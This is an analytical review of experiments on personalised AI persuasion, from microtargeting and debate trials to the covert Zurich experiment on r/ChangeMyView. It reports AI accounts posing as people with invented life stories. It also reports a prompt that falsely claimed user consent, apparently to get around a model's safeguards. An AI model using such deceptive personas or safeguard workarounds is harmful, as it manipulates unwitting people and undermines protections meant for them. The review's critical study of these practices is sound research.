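The post alone gives a model much of the information it needs to write a reply. People on r/ChangeMyView explain why they hold their views, and the woman on the town forum said she was worried about shoppers. A profile helps only if it adds something relevant to the argument that the post left out. Her dislike of council spending might qualify, but her age probably doesn't.

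Group traits are also a weak guide to what an individual thinks. Rescala and colleagues asked four models to predict whether voters on a debate website were for, against or undecided on questions about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment before they read a debate. Working from the voters' traits, the models were right 41–43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A conventional classifier trained on data from the site reached 58%. Newer models may do better, but part of the difficulty is that people with the same traits can hold different views.

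A wrong guess may also put the reader off. If a reply treats someone as a thrifty conservative when they are neither, they may find it presumptuous and stop reading. The evidence that models guess wrongly is much better than the evidence on how readers react, but the reaction matters because it can cancel the gain from correct guesses. Suppose a correct profile adds 1 point to a reply's persuasive effect and a wrong one takes away 2. If the profile is right for 70% of readers, the average gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.1 points. If it is right for only 65%, the personalised reply does slightly worse on average than the generic one.

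## Trials of tailoring to individuals and groups

In most trials of tailoring, participants report their own age, party or personality in a survey, and the researchers pass the answers to the model. The accuracy of the profile therefore depends mainly on the participants' honesty. A persuader who infers the same traits from old posts will make more mistakes, so the gains in these trials are probably larger than the same model could achieve with guessed traits.

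### Static messages

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested targeting without a language model. They showed advertisements about US policy issues to one group and used machine learning to estimate which advertisement worked best on each kind of person. New participants then saw the advertisement estimated to work best on someone like them. The researchers compared this with showing everyone the advertisement with the best average result and with picking one at random.

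When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, targeting beat the simpler strategies by an average of 70% or more, but the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies. Matching on more than one trait added no detectable benefit. Targeting helped less when the researchers used it to choose which policy to raise with each person. A 70% advantage can also be small in absolute terms, adding only 1.4 points if an ordinary advertisement moves opinion by 2.

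Tappin and colleagues knew from their first group which advertisements had persuaded which people. A language model with a profile in its prompt has no such evidence and has to infer what would persuade, for example, a religious conservative man of 61. In *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) test how well GPT-4 does this. Their web application inserted each participant's demographic and political details into a prompt, and GPT-4 wrote a message for that person on the spot. The experiment had 8,587 participants and covered four political issues. Personalised messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points and generic ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could easily produce.

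Hackenburg and Margetts offer two explanations. Tailoring a text to its reader may not be very effective, or GPT-4 may have been bad at it, since language models do not reliably reflect the opinions of narrow demographic groups. Hackenburg also doubted that more intimate data, such as personality estimates or browsing history, would help much if basic traits did not. This conflicts with Teeny and Matz's view that personality and moral values are better targets than demographics.

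Trials of psychological matching have had more positive results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with a total of 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT wrote messages to suit readers' psychological profiles, such as their personality or political ideology. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that these messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones in areas including marketing, politics and health. Simchon and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rephrase political advertisements to suit the "Big Five" personality traits, which include openness and extraversion. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tailored advertisements were slightly more persuasive than generic ones.

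### Outcomes, comparisons and samples

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for a policy. Matz and colleagues relied partly on readers' ratings of how persuasive or effective a message was, which can differ from real changes of mind, and partly on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments on charitable giving in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality. This changed participants' trust and empathy but did not consistently change their decisions about donating.

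The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because tailoring has sometimes raised donations too. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones only in the second. The paper attributes the difference to a closer match in the second study between the people who created the messages and those who received them.

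Both studies also included falsely personalised appeals, written for a different kind of person from the reader. These did worse than both the generic and the correctly personalised appeals. A wrong profile can therefore be worse than no profile, as the arithmetic at the end of the previous section assumed.

This also makes the choice of comparison message important. Suppose a generic message moves opinion by 5 points, a correctly tailored one by 5.4, and one tailored to the wrong person by 3. A researcher who compares the two tailored messages will find a difference of 2.4 points and may credit it to personalisation. But 2 of those points arise because the mismatched message is less persuasive than the generic one, so a campaign that already sends the generic message would gain only 0.4 points by tailoring it.

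The type of participant explains less of the split in results, because nearly all the trials in this section recruited people through online survey platforms, mostly in the United States or Britain. Sample size matters more. The four studies by Matz and colleagues averaged fewer than 450 people each, so their significant results may be exaggerated. Nobody has yet given the same tailored and generic messages to a large sample and recorded both ratings and changes of opinion, which would show how much of the split comes from the choice of measure alone.

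### Writing as a fellow partisan

A writer can also tailor a message to a group by sounding like one of its members. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used accounts that posed as liberal Americans to discourage liberals from supporting Hillary Clinton. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of impersonation makes AI-written messages more persuasive.

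In one trial, researchers had GPT-4 write messages of about 187 words for and against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. For some messages, they prompted GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican and to choose arguments that such a person would find persuasive, without revealing the party. For others, they gave it no role. The 4,955 participants were split almost evenly between the two parties. Each read one message on each issue, except for a control group that read none.

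The table shows how much more persuasive a message in the voice of the reader's own party was than the alternatives, in points on a 100-point scale. A minus sign means it was less persuasive. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Message | Compared with the other party's voice | Compared with no role |
|---|---|---|
| All three issues, arguing for the claim | +1.71 | +1.23 |
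| All three issues, arguing against the claim | +0.58 | −1.28 |
| "Elections are rigged" | +4.26* | +2.55 |
| "Vaccine mandates are not a good response" | +3.69* | −0.33 |

Across all the issues, having GPT-4 imitate the reader's party brought no significant gain over giving it no role. The gain when it argued for the claims and the loss when it argued against them almost cancel out. In the vaccine row, messages in the voice of the reader's own party beat those in the other party's voice by 3.69 points but did no better than the plain message, so the difference arose because the other party's voice put readers off.

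The researchers also collected messages from eight professional political consultants, all Democrats. When arguing for the claims, GPT-4 in the voice of the reader's party beat the consultants by 4.24 points, and GPT-4 with no role beat them by 3.01 points. Most of the advantage therefore didn't come from the role, so comparing only with human writers would also have been misleading.

GPT-4 may not have played its roles convincingly, as participants correctly identified the party it was imitating only 46% of the time. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it may have misjudged what partisans believe, or reduced each party to an off-putting stereotype. They also told it not to use open party cues, which earlier research has found persuasive and a real influence operation could use. Each combination of role, issue and side had only three messages, so a few unusually good or bad ones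 could have affected the results for individual issues.

### The debate experiment

Hackenburg and Margetts had tested only static messages, and Hackenburg thought it plausible, perhaps even likely, that tailoring would make more difference in a longer exchange. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans and ran 600 debates on 30 propositions, one of which was that students should have to wear school uniforms.

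The researchers randomly assigned participants a side and had them debate another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In half the debates, one side received the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more persuasive. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

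The researchers compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no profile. The table shows the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

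Only the first of these differences is statistically significant. The 81.2% figure does not measure the gain from the profile, but Salvi and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with and without a profile directly. That difference was barely significant (P = 0.04), meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this large about 4% of the time.

The article's main text does not give the size of this difference, but its other figures allow an estimate. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the profile raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. The P value implies a 95% interval of very roughly 2% to 120%. In the earlier example, where human debaters had a 40% chance of persuading someone, GPT-4 would have a chance of about 45% without a profile and 55% with one, so the profile would account for 10 of the 15 extra percentage points.

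Another figure from the experiment, 64.4%, is the 81.2% result in a different form (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). When personalised GPT-4 and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64.4% of the time. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* calls this figure GPT-4's "success rate" with a profile, but it is not the share of opponents that GPT-4 persuaded.

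Such misreadings can affect later research. *Successive Training Stages* used the 81.2% figure to decide how many participants to recruit. If the gain from the profile were 49%, a trial designed to detect it would need more than twice as many people. The 2024 working paper is an earlier report of the same experiment and so does not independently confirm the result, but readers may also mistake it for a second experiment because it has 820 participants and slightly different results (81.7% and 21.3%).

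The experiment was a good controlled comparison of people with GPT-4, but it was small for measuring the effect of a profile. Each version of GPT-4 debated 150 people. By the formula given earlier, a trial with groups of that size and a spread of 20 points on a 100-point scale can reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 points or more. Adjusting for initial opinions lowers this threshold, but not enough to detect a gain of half a point.

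Salvi and colleagues could not explain why the profile helped. GPT-4's texts with and without it were very similar in length, tone and other measurable features, so they suspect that the profile led the model to raise different issues. Their prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each stage of the debate. The choice of arguments matters more when there is so little space, and information about the opponent might help a model choose.

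### The large British experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues later tested personalisation on a much larger scale, in the experiments on British adults mentioned earlier. They ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. In all, 42,357 people took part. The usually cited figure of 76,977 is higher because it counts some people more than once, as they joined more than one study.

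Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Those in the persuasion groups then chatted with a model for between two and ten turns, while it tried to move them towards a position the researchers had chosen. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its persuasion strategy and whether it received personal information. They tested three ways of using that information:

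- In the first study, they added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the prompt.
- In the second, they fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations, about half of which included the rating, the explanation and nine further details, such as age, education, ideology and party.
- In the second and third, a reward model chose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, either with or without the same details about the participant.

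The researchers averaged the comparisons between personalised and generic conversations, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. Generic conversations moved opinion by 8.5 points, so this was an increase of about 5%. The gain was similar across the three methods and never exceeded 1 point.

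This is the most precise estimate available. The interval excludes zero, so personalisation probably did help a little. It is also narrow enough to make an average gain of several points from these methods very unlikely, which none of the smaller trials could establish. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, but the main results held when the researchers assumed that these people had not changed their minds.

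The third method came closest to what Tappin and colleagues had done with advertisements. Its reward model was trained on more than 56,000 conversations with known outcomes, which included evidence of what had worked on people with particular traits. It still gained less than a point from the personal details. However, it could only select among replies that followed the same persuasion strategy, and a system that could also vary the strategy for each person might gain more.

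The experiments also provide some evidence on tailoring to moral values, which Teeny and Matz had thought promising. One of the eight persuasion strategies was to connect the model's position to the audience's core moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues found this less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But most of the models using this strategy had to infer the person's values from the conversation, so the result is not a direct test of the theory.

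Conversation may reduce the value of a profile. Someone who opposes a policy because of its cost will probably say so within a turn or two, which gives a generic model the same information. The small gain in the first study is therefore the benefit of having a person's opinion and reasons in advance rather than learning them during the chat. A profile could matter more in a single reply, where the model can't gather this information first, but Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain there.

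An average of 0.43 points could also result from a larger effect on a minority. If personalisation moved one person in ten by an extra 4.3 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would be the same. A campaign could take advantage of this only if it could identify those people in advance.

### Two chatbot trials published since

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether tailoring to values adds anything when a chatbot already responds to a person's specific belief. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Participants described the fraud they believed had occurred, and the AI checked their claims and argued against that particular theory. One version tailored only the information, while the other also appealed to the person's values.

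Both versions reduced participants' confidence in their claims, compared with a control conversation and with a simple statement that the theory was wrong. The AI was therefore persuasive when it addressed what people had said, but adding an appeal to values made no significant difference. The experiments could easily have missed a small benefit, though. Even if the researchers had divided all 1,802 people between the two versions, they could have reliably detected only differences of about 2.6 points or more, assuming the same 20-point spread as before.

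In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned 266 people to one of three groups. One group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. The other two debated a generic or a personalised version of GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. The researchers gave the personalised version each participant's demographics, some personality traits, general opinions and written argument on the topic. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points after the statement, 0.87 after the generic chat and 0.93 after the personalised one.

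Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the change, but their data on people do not support this. Neither chatbot's effect differed significantly from the statement's. The two chatbots differed by 0.06 points, and the published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 0.4. On a 100-point scale, the difference is about 1.5 points (interval about −8 to 11). The researchers also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so a person who hardened their position counted the same as one who moved towards the chatbot's view.

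The chatbots' positions shifted more than the participants' did. Both chatbots started out opposing the participant, but by the end the generic one had moved 1.19 points on the five-point scale and the personalised one 1.48, mostly towards the participant's view. The difference between the chatbots could be due to chance, but if a profile does make a model more likely to agree with someone, that will offset some of the benefit of personalisation.

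### Newer models and longer histories

None of the political trials in this section used a model newer than those in the British experiments, which ended in May 2025. *Successive Training Stages* appeared in October 2026 but tested GPT-4 and modified versions of a small Llama 3.1 model. Its 835 participants read texts on ten political issues. GPT-4 had each reader's profile, but its texts changed attitudes no more than neutral ones did (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). A profile therefore does not guarantee persuasion, although the study, as noted earlier, could not isolate the profile's effect. More capable models have since appeared and may be better at judging which facts about a person matter.

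The trials also gave models much less information than a long posting history contains. Salvi and colleagues supplied six facts about each participant, and the British experiments supplied a rating, a short explanation and nine details. But the covert Reddit experiment, covered in the next section, used traits guessed from people's posting histories.

In the nearest controlled test of a longer conversation history, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships, not politics, with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered summaries of earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a detailed survey, and a third had no personal information. Repeated use affected how competent and useful participants found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. People who used the personalised versions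 did seek advice and share information differently.

Akbulut and colleagues also cite a trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025) in which giving a chatbot access to past conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. People may be more open to political arguments from something they regard as a friend, even if the arguments are no better tailored to them. Neither trial tested this, and a stranger replying once in a thread would have no such relationship with the reader.

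### How the results fit together

The table brings together the trials that compared tailored messages with an alternative. Points are on a 100-point scale unless the table says otherwise.

| Study | Model | What the researchers tailored | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | None | Choice of advertisement, by reader traits | Best average or random advertisement | At least 70% larger effect, mainly on one of two policies |
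| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 | Message, by demographics and politics | Generic message | 4.83 against 6.20 points, not significant |
| Matz and colleagues | ChatGPT | Message, by psychological profile | Non-personalised message | More influential, partly on readers' own ratings |
| Simchon and colleagues | ChatGPT | Political advertisement, by personality | Generic advertisement | Slightly more persuasive |
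| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Various | Donation appeal, by recipient | Generic appeal | Higher donations in one of two studies |
| Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4 | Voice, by reader's party | No role | +1.23 points arguing for, −1.28 against, neither significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Debate, by six personal facts | Generic GPT-4 | About 49% higher odds (calculated above), P = 0.04 |
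| Hackenburg and colleagues | 19 models | Conversation, by opinion, reasons and personal details | Generic conversation | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Hopkins and colleagues | AI chatbot | Conversation, by values | Conversation tailored to the stated belief only | No significant difference |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Debate, by traits and opinions | Generic chatbot | 0.93 against 0.87 on a five-point scale, not significant |

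Most of these results are consistent with a small average benefit from personalisation. As the earlier calculations showed, most small trials would miss a gain of around half a point, and the few that detected one would exaggerate it. Those few are also likely to get the most attention.

Even the debate experiment's result is just about compatible with a gain this small. On a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.43 points is about 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly 4% higher odds, which is near the bottom of the 2% to 120% interval estimated above. If personalisation had the same effect in both settings, the debate experiment greatly overestimated it.

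The effect may also differ between settings. In the British experiments, models could make many factual claims over several turns, and doing so was closely linked to their persuasiveness. A model could therefore try several arguments without a profile to show which would suit the person best. In the debates, GPT-4 had room for only a few sentences, and a profile may be more useful when a model has to pick one argument. But Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit in single messages, so brevity alone cannot explain the difference. Testing this idea would require a large trial that varies both the length of the reply and the use of a profile.

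## The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Participants in the trials described so far knew that they were taking part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich compared personalised and generic replies on people who did not know. They posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView from accounts that passed for ordinary members, and counted how many won a delta. They gave up plans for a full paper after the forum's moderators exposed the experiment, so the only account of the results is a short extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

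### From post to reply

The researchers registered their plan in advance and automated most of the work. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check whether each new post could be answered using only knowledge from before 2024, because the models writing the replies had little information about later events. A program then randomly assigned the post to one of three kinds of reply, balancing the groups by topic and by how easy the posts were to read.

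The generic and personalised replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For a generic reply, the models received only the post's title and text. For a personalised reply, another model first read the original poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas before the experiment began.

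In all three groups, the system drafted 16 replies to each post. A language model judged them in a knockout tournament, and one of the undisclosed accounts posted the winner after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes.

### Personalised and generic replies

The system replied to 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted. The table shows how often each kind of reply won a delta. It also shows where that rate would rank among individual forum members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and among "experts", who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

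| Kind of reply | Won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among members | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

Personalised replies won deltas more often than generic ones, by 1.2 percentage points. The abstract does not give the size of each group, but if the 478 posts were split evenly among three groups, each had about 159. In that case, about 29 personalised replies and 27 generic ones won deltas, a difference of about two replies.

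The usual formula for the 95% interval around a difference between two rates is:

*difference ± 1.96 × √(rate₁ × (1 − rate₁) / n₁ + rate₂ × (1 − rate₂) / n₂)*

The persuasion rate was 0.180 with personalisation and 0.168 without it, with 159 posts in each group. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to +10 points. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that personalisation helped, but it can't rule out a large benefit or a moderate harm.

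The result is easier to compare with the debate experiment in the previous section when converted to odds. Personalisation raised the odds of a delta by about 9%, with an interval of roughly −39% to +94%. That range includes zero, the gain of about 4% that would correspond to the large British experiments, and the gain of about 49% estimated from the debates, so we can't tell from the Reddit result which is closest to the truth.

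A trial of this size could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 17% to 30%. To detect a true difference of 1.2 percentage points, the researchers would have needed nearly 16,000 usable posts in each group, which would have taken about 22 years to collect at the rate they were going.

Some press reports presented the experiment as a success for personalisation, even though generic replies did almost as well as personalised ones. A heading in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* credited personalised AI with the highest persuasive power, although the article also gave the generic rate. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) described how well the personalised replies had done but did not mention the generic replies' similar results.

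The experiment also tested only a narrow form of personalisation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the instructions for guessing users' traits, which reduced most traits to a few categories. Political orientation, for example, could be progressive, conservative, centrist or unknown. A hundred posts and comments can reveal much more, including opinions and experiences directly relevant to the argument. The Zurich researchers kept only the traits, although Park and colleagues' prediction system did better with summaries of relevant old posts.

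The method of choosing replies may have weakened the personalisation further. The researchers describe giving the guessed traits to the models that wrote the drafts, but do not mention giving them to the judge that chose among them. If the judge did not have the traits, it might have chosen a draft that looked stronger in general over the one that best suited the reader.

Many of the comments contained invented life stories, a tactic separate from personalisation. According to Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, the researchers allowed the models to make up a persona and past experiences. The Decoder linked this tactic to the personalised group, but generic replies could use it too, because a persona describes the supposed writer and requires no information about the reader.

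### Why community-aligned replies did worse

Community-aligned replies won deltas about half as often as generic ones. The gap was 7.8 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 15, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation. This doesn't show that fitting a reply to a forum makes it less persuasive, because the two groups also used different models. The generic replies came from three unmodified models made by three companies, while the community-aligned replies all came from a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Comparing it with ordinary GPT-4o would have isolated the effect of the fine-tuning.

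Fine-tuning may have lowered the quality of the replies, because the training examples were human comments. A comment can win a delta because the poster was already wavering, so the training set probably included many ordinary arguments. If the unmodified models already argued better than most people on the forum, learning to write like its members would have made their replies worse.

The tournament may also have helped the generic group more, because choosing the best of 16 drafts is most useful when the drafts differ. Three models are likely to produce more varied drafts than one.

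### Did the models beat human commenters?

The researchers emphasised that all three kinds of AI reply succeeded between three and almost seven times as often as human comments. For the human rate, they counted only direct replies to a post, which the forum's rules require to challenge some part of the poster's view. They counted a reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, so human commenters got credit for arguments that took several messages to work.

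The researchers randomly assigned the three kinds of AI reply, but not the human comments. Forum members chose which posts to answer, when to answer and how much effort to make. The human average includes hurried comments of a line or two, whereas the AI comments had a median length of 226 words. The percentiles partly address this, since even among experts only a few had a higher delta rate than the generic replies. The AI accounts also replied early, when a poster is more likely to be reading, but the researchers report that the results held after they adjusted for timing.

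The discarded posts are a bigger concern, because they made up 55% of the total. The forum expects posters to start answering challenges within three hours, and those who lose interest may be more likely to delete their posts or have moderators remove them. The remaining posters would then be unusually engaged and perhaps unusually willing to give deltas. It is unclear from the abstract whether the human rate included comments on deleted posts. If it did, this difference would exaggerate the AI advantage.

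On the pessimistic assumption that none of the 583 discarded posts had produced a delta, and if deletions were spread evenly across the groups, the rates would fall to 8.1% for personalised replies, 7.6% for generic ones and 4.1% for community-aligned ones. The first two would still be well above the human rate of 2.7%, but the third could not be reliably distinguished from it. Deletions could also distort the comparison between personalised and generic replies if one kind led more posters to delete their posts.

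The system had another advantage over people because it could select from 16 drafts, while people usually write one. Anyone using AI to persuade could do the same, so it is fair to include this step when judging what such a system can achieve. But the result does not show how a single AI draft would have compared with a human comment.

Some participants in the experiment may have been bots. Alpert and Adams (2025) argue in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the researchers may have measured how well language models persuade other language models. Random assignment should have spread any bots evenly across the three kinds of AI reply, so they are unlikely to have biased comparisons between those kinds. They could have inflated the AI replies' advantage over human ones, but only if they gave deltas more readily to AI-written text. The Atlantic raises the possibility that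 some human commenters also used AI. If it helped them, the measured human success rate would be too high and the true AI advantage larger than reported.

Many of the arguments had little to do with politics. The Atlantic found AI comments on diversity programmes and the housing crisis, but also on pit bulls and whether browsing Reddit is a waste of time. People may change their minds more easily about non-political subjects than about abortion or immigration. The researchers report consistent results across topics, but about 70 deltas in total were too few to estimate the success rate for political posts with any precision.

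Later experiments, in which participants knew they were taking part in a study, provided better evidence that AI can be more persuasive than people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI directly with people including professional canvassers and champion debaters, and found AI reliably more persuasive.

### Conflicting counts

Published accounts of the experiment give different totals, partly because they count different things. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) relied on the moderators and the researchers. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of the comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission.

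| Source | Accounts | Comments | Posts or threads | Deltas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | | | 1,061, of which 478 kept | about 70 (calculated from the rates) |
| The Washington Post | 34 launched, 13 remaining | about 1,700 | | |
| The Decoder | | 1,783 | | 137 |
| Jaidka and Ahmed | 33 | 1,532 | 1,515 | 6 to 12 per account |

The researchers told forum members that they had tried to launch 34 accounts, but that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, meaning the accounts could still post but other people couldn't see what they wrote. The remaining 13 accounts wrote most of the visible comments. Across those 13, 137 deltas would average between 10 and 11 per account, which is within the range that Jaidka and Ahmed give.

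The gap between 1,061 posts and 1,515 threads is harder to explain. The archive covers 33 accounts, so it probably includes some that Reddit had hidden, and nobody could have rewarded comments from those accounts. It also contains comments from four other Reddit forums. The totals of about 1,700 and 1,783 may include follow-up replies or comments that had disappeared before the moderators compiled the archive, but no one has published a full explanation of how the figures fit together.

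The two delta totals differ because the abstract covers only the 478 posts that survived. The other 67 or so deltas presumably came mostly from posts that were later deleted. Even if all 1,783 comments had been visible, 137 deltas would mean a success rate of 7.7%, nearly three times the human rate. The discrepancies therefore cast more doubt on the size of the AI advantage than on its existence. Neither the 137 deltas nor the archived comments are broken down by kind of reply, so they can't be used to assess the effect of personalisation.

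### The dispute over consent

In April 2024, the researchers asked a University of Zurich ethics committee to review the project. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, their request covered four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion, one of which involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The university told 404 Media that such advice was not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for their own work. The researchers' abstract describes the study as approved by the committee and does not mention these recommendations.

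The researchers did not ask anyone on the forum for consent, and they broke its rule against undisclosed AI-written comments. In the instructions for guessing users' traits, they also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about privacy. Trott suggests this was meant to get around the model's safeguards.

The moderators also accused the researchers of changing their method without a new ethics review. The Decoder and Alpert and Adams both report the moderators' claim that the committee had considered values-based arguments, and that the researchers later switched to replies tailored to people's guessed traits. The charge is serious because profiling strangers raises privacy questions that values-based arguments do not. The researchers responded that they had used only broad demographic traits and had taken steps to protect privacy.

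The researchers argued that the experiment had to be secret because people may behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and because a malicious campaign would not warn its targets. They considered the subject important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules and pointed out that a member of the team had checked every comment for harmful content. But Trott notes that their registered plan allowed this check "before or shortly after" publication, so a harmful comment could have appeared before anyone caught it.

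The moderators said they would have refused permission. They were not opposed to research on the forum, and one of them told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that they gladly helped researchers who approached them first. This moderator said the Zurich experiment was different because the team had manipulated members instead of only observing them. The moderators contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's test, described earlier, which used a downloaded copy of forum posts. That test deceived no one, but it measured only raters' opinions.

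Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing to send formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. He said that neither Reddit nor the moderators had known about the work in advance. Reddit later told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them, which fits the 21 early shadow bans.

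The university first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate given their value. It also said that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. After the affair became public, the university changed its position. It announced an investigation and said that the ethics committee would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

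Outside researchers mostly sided with the moderators. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told The Atlantic that the experiment was the worst ethics violation in internet research she had ever seen. Several scholars judged it worse than a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered people's news feeds to see whether their mood changed. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it also damaged the forum, since members could no longer be sure they were talking to people. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) treats the case as a mismatch between what researchers considered acceptable and what the people they studied expected.

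Ethics boards sometimes allow researchers to deceive participants, but Trott explains that they normally require low risk, high scientific value and a prompt explanation afterwards. He finds the Zurich team's case weak on both risk and value. He argues that if covert AI persuasion is dangerous enough to need urgent study, researchers cannot assume that their own use of it was harmless. The team believed that only a realistic setting could reveal the danger, and a live forum did offer realism that paid trials could not. But the experiment was far too small to measure what personalisation added, so it produced very little knowledge on that question to weigh against the harm.

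Researchers can also hide a chatbot's persuasive purpose from people who know they are in a study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.

### Withdrawal and later research

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. They wanted to explain the experiment to the forum's members and, according to one moderator, were surprised by the hostile response. The moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish, but the researchers refused. After more than a month of discussion, the moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April, without naming the researchers.

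Within days, the researchers apologised in full, promised not to publish the results and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The university said the researchers had made the decision themselves. One of the team told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats. Reddit banned the accounts and removed their comments.

The withdrawal left the main findings almost impossible to check. The archive that the moderators released does not show which comments were generic, personalised or community-aligned, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Jaidka and Ahmed used the archive to study what the comments said, and found that the AI accounts claimed a personal identity in 43% of them. In June 2026, they could still cite only the extended abstract for the experiment's results, and its authors remained anonymous.

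## Why AI-written replies persuade without a profile

Generic replies did almost as well as personalised ones in both the covert Reddit experiment and the large British experiments, so most of the persuasive effect must come from something a model can do without a profile. The leading explanation is that the model answers what people say with many relevant factual claims, faster than a human could.

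Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied chatbots that argued for election candidates in three countries and concluded that they relied on relevant facts and evidence more than on sophisticated psychological techniques. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which the target of a covert campaign would not know.

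### Conversations and facts

In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether conversation adds to persuasion by giving some participants a 200-word message to read instead of a chat. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by a further 2.94 and 3.60 points, which the researchers report as gains of 41% and 52%. The GPT-4o figures are slightly inconsistent, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, but conversation was clearly more persuasive either way.

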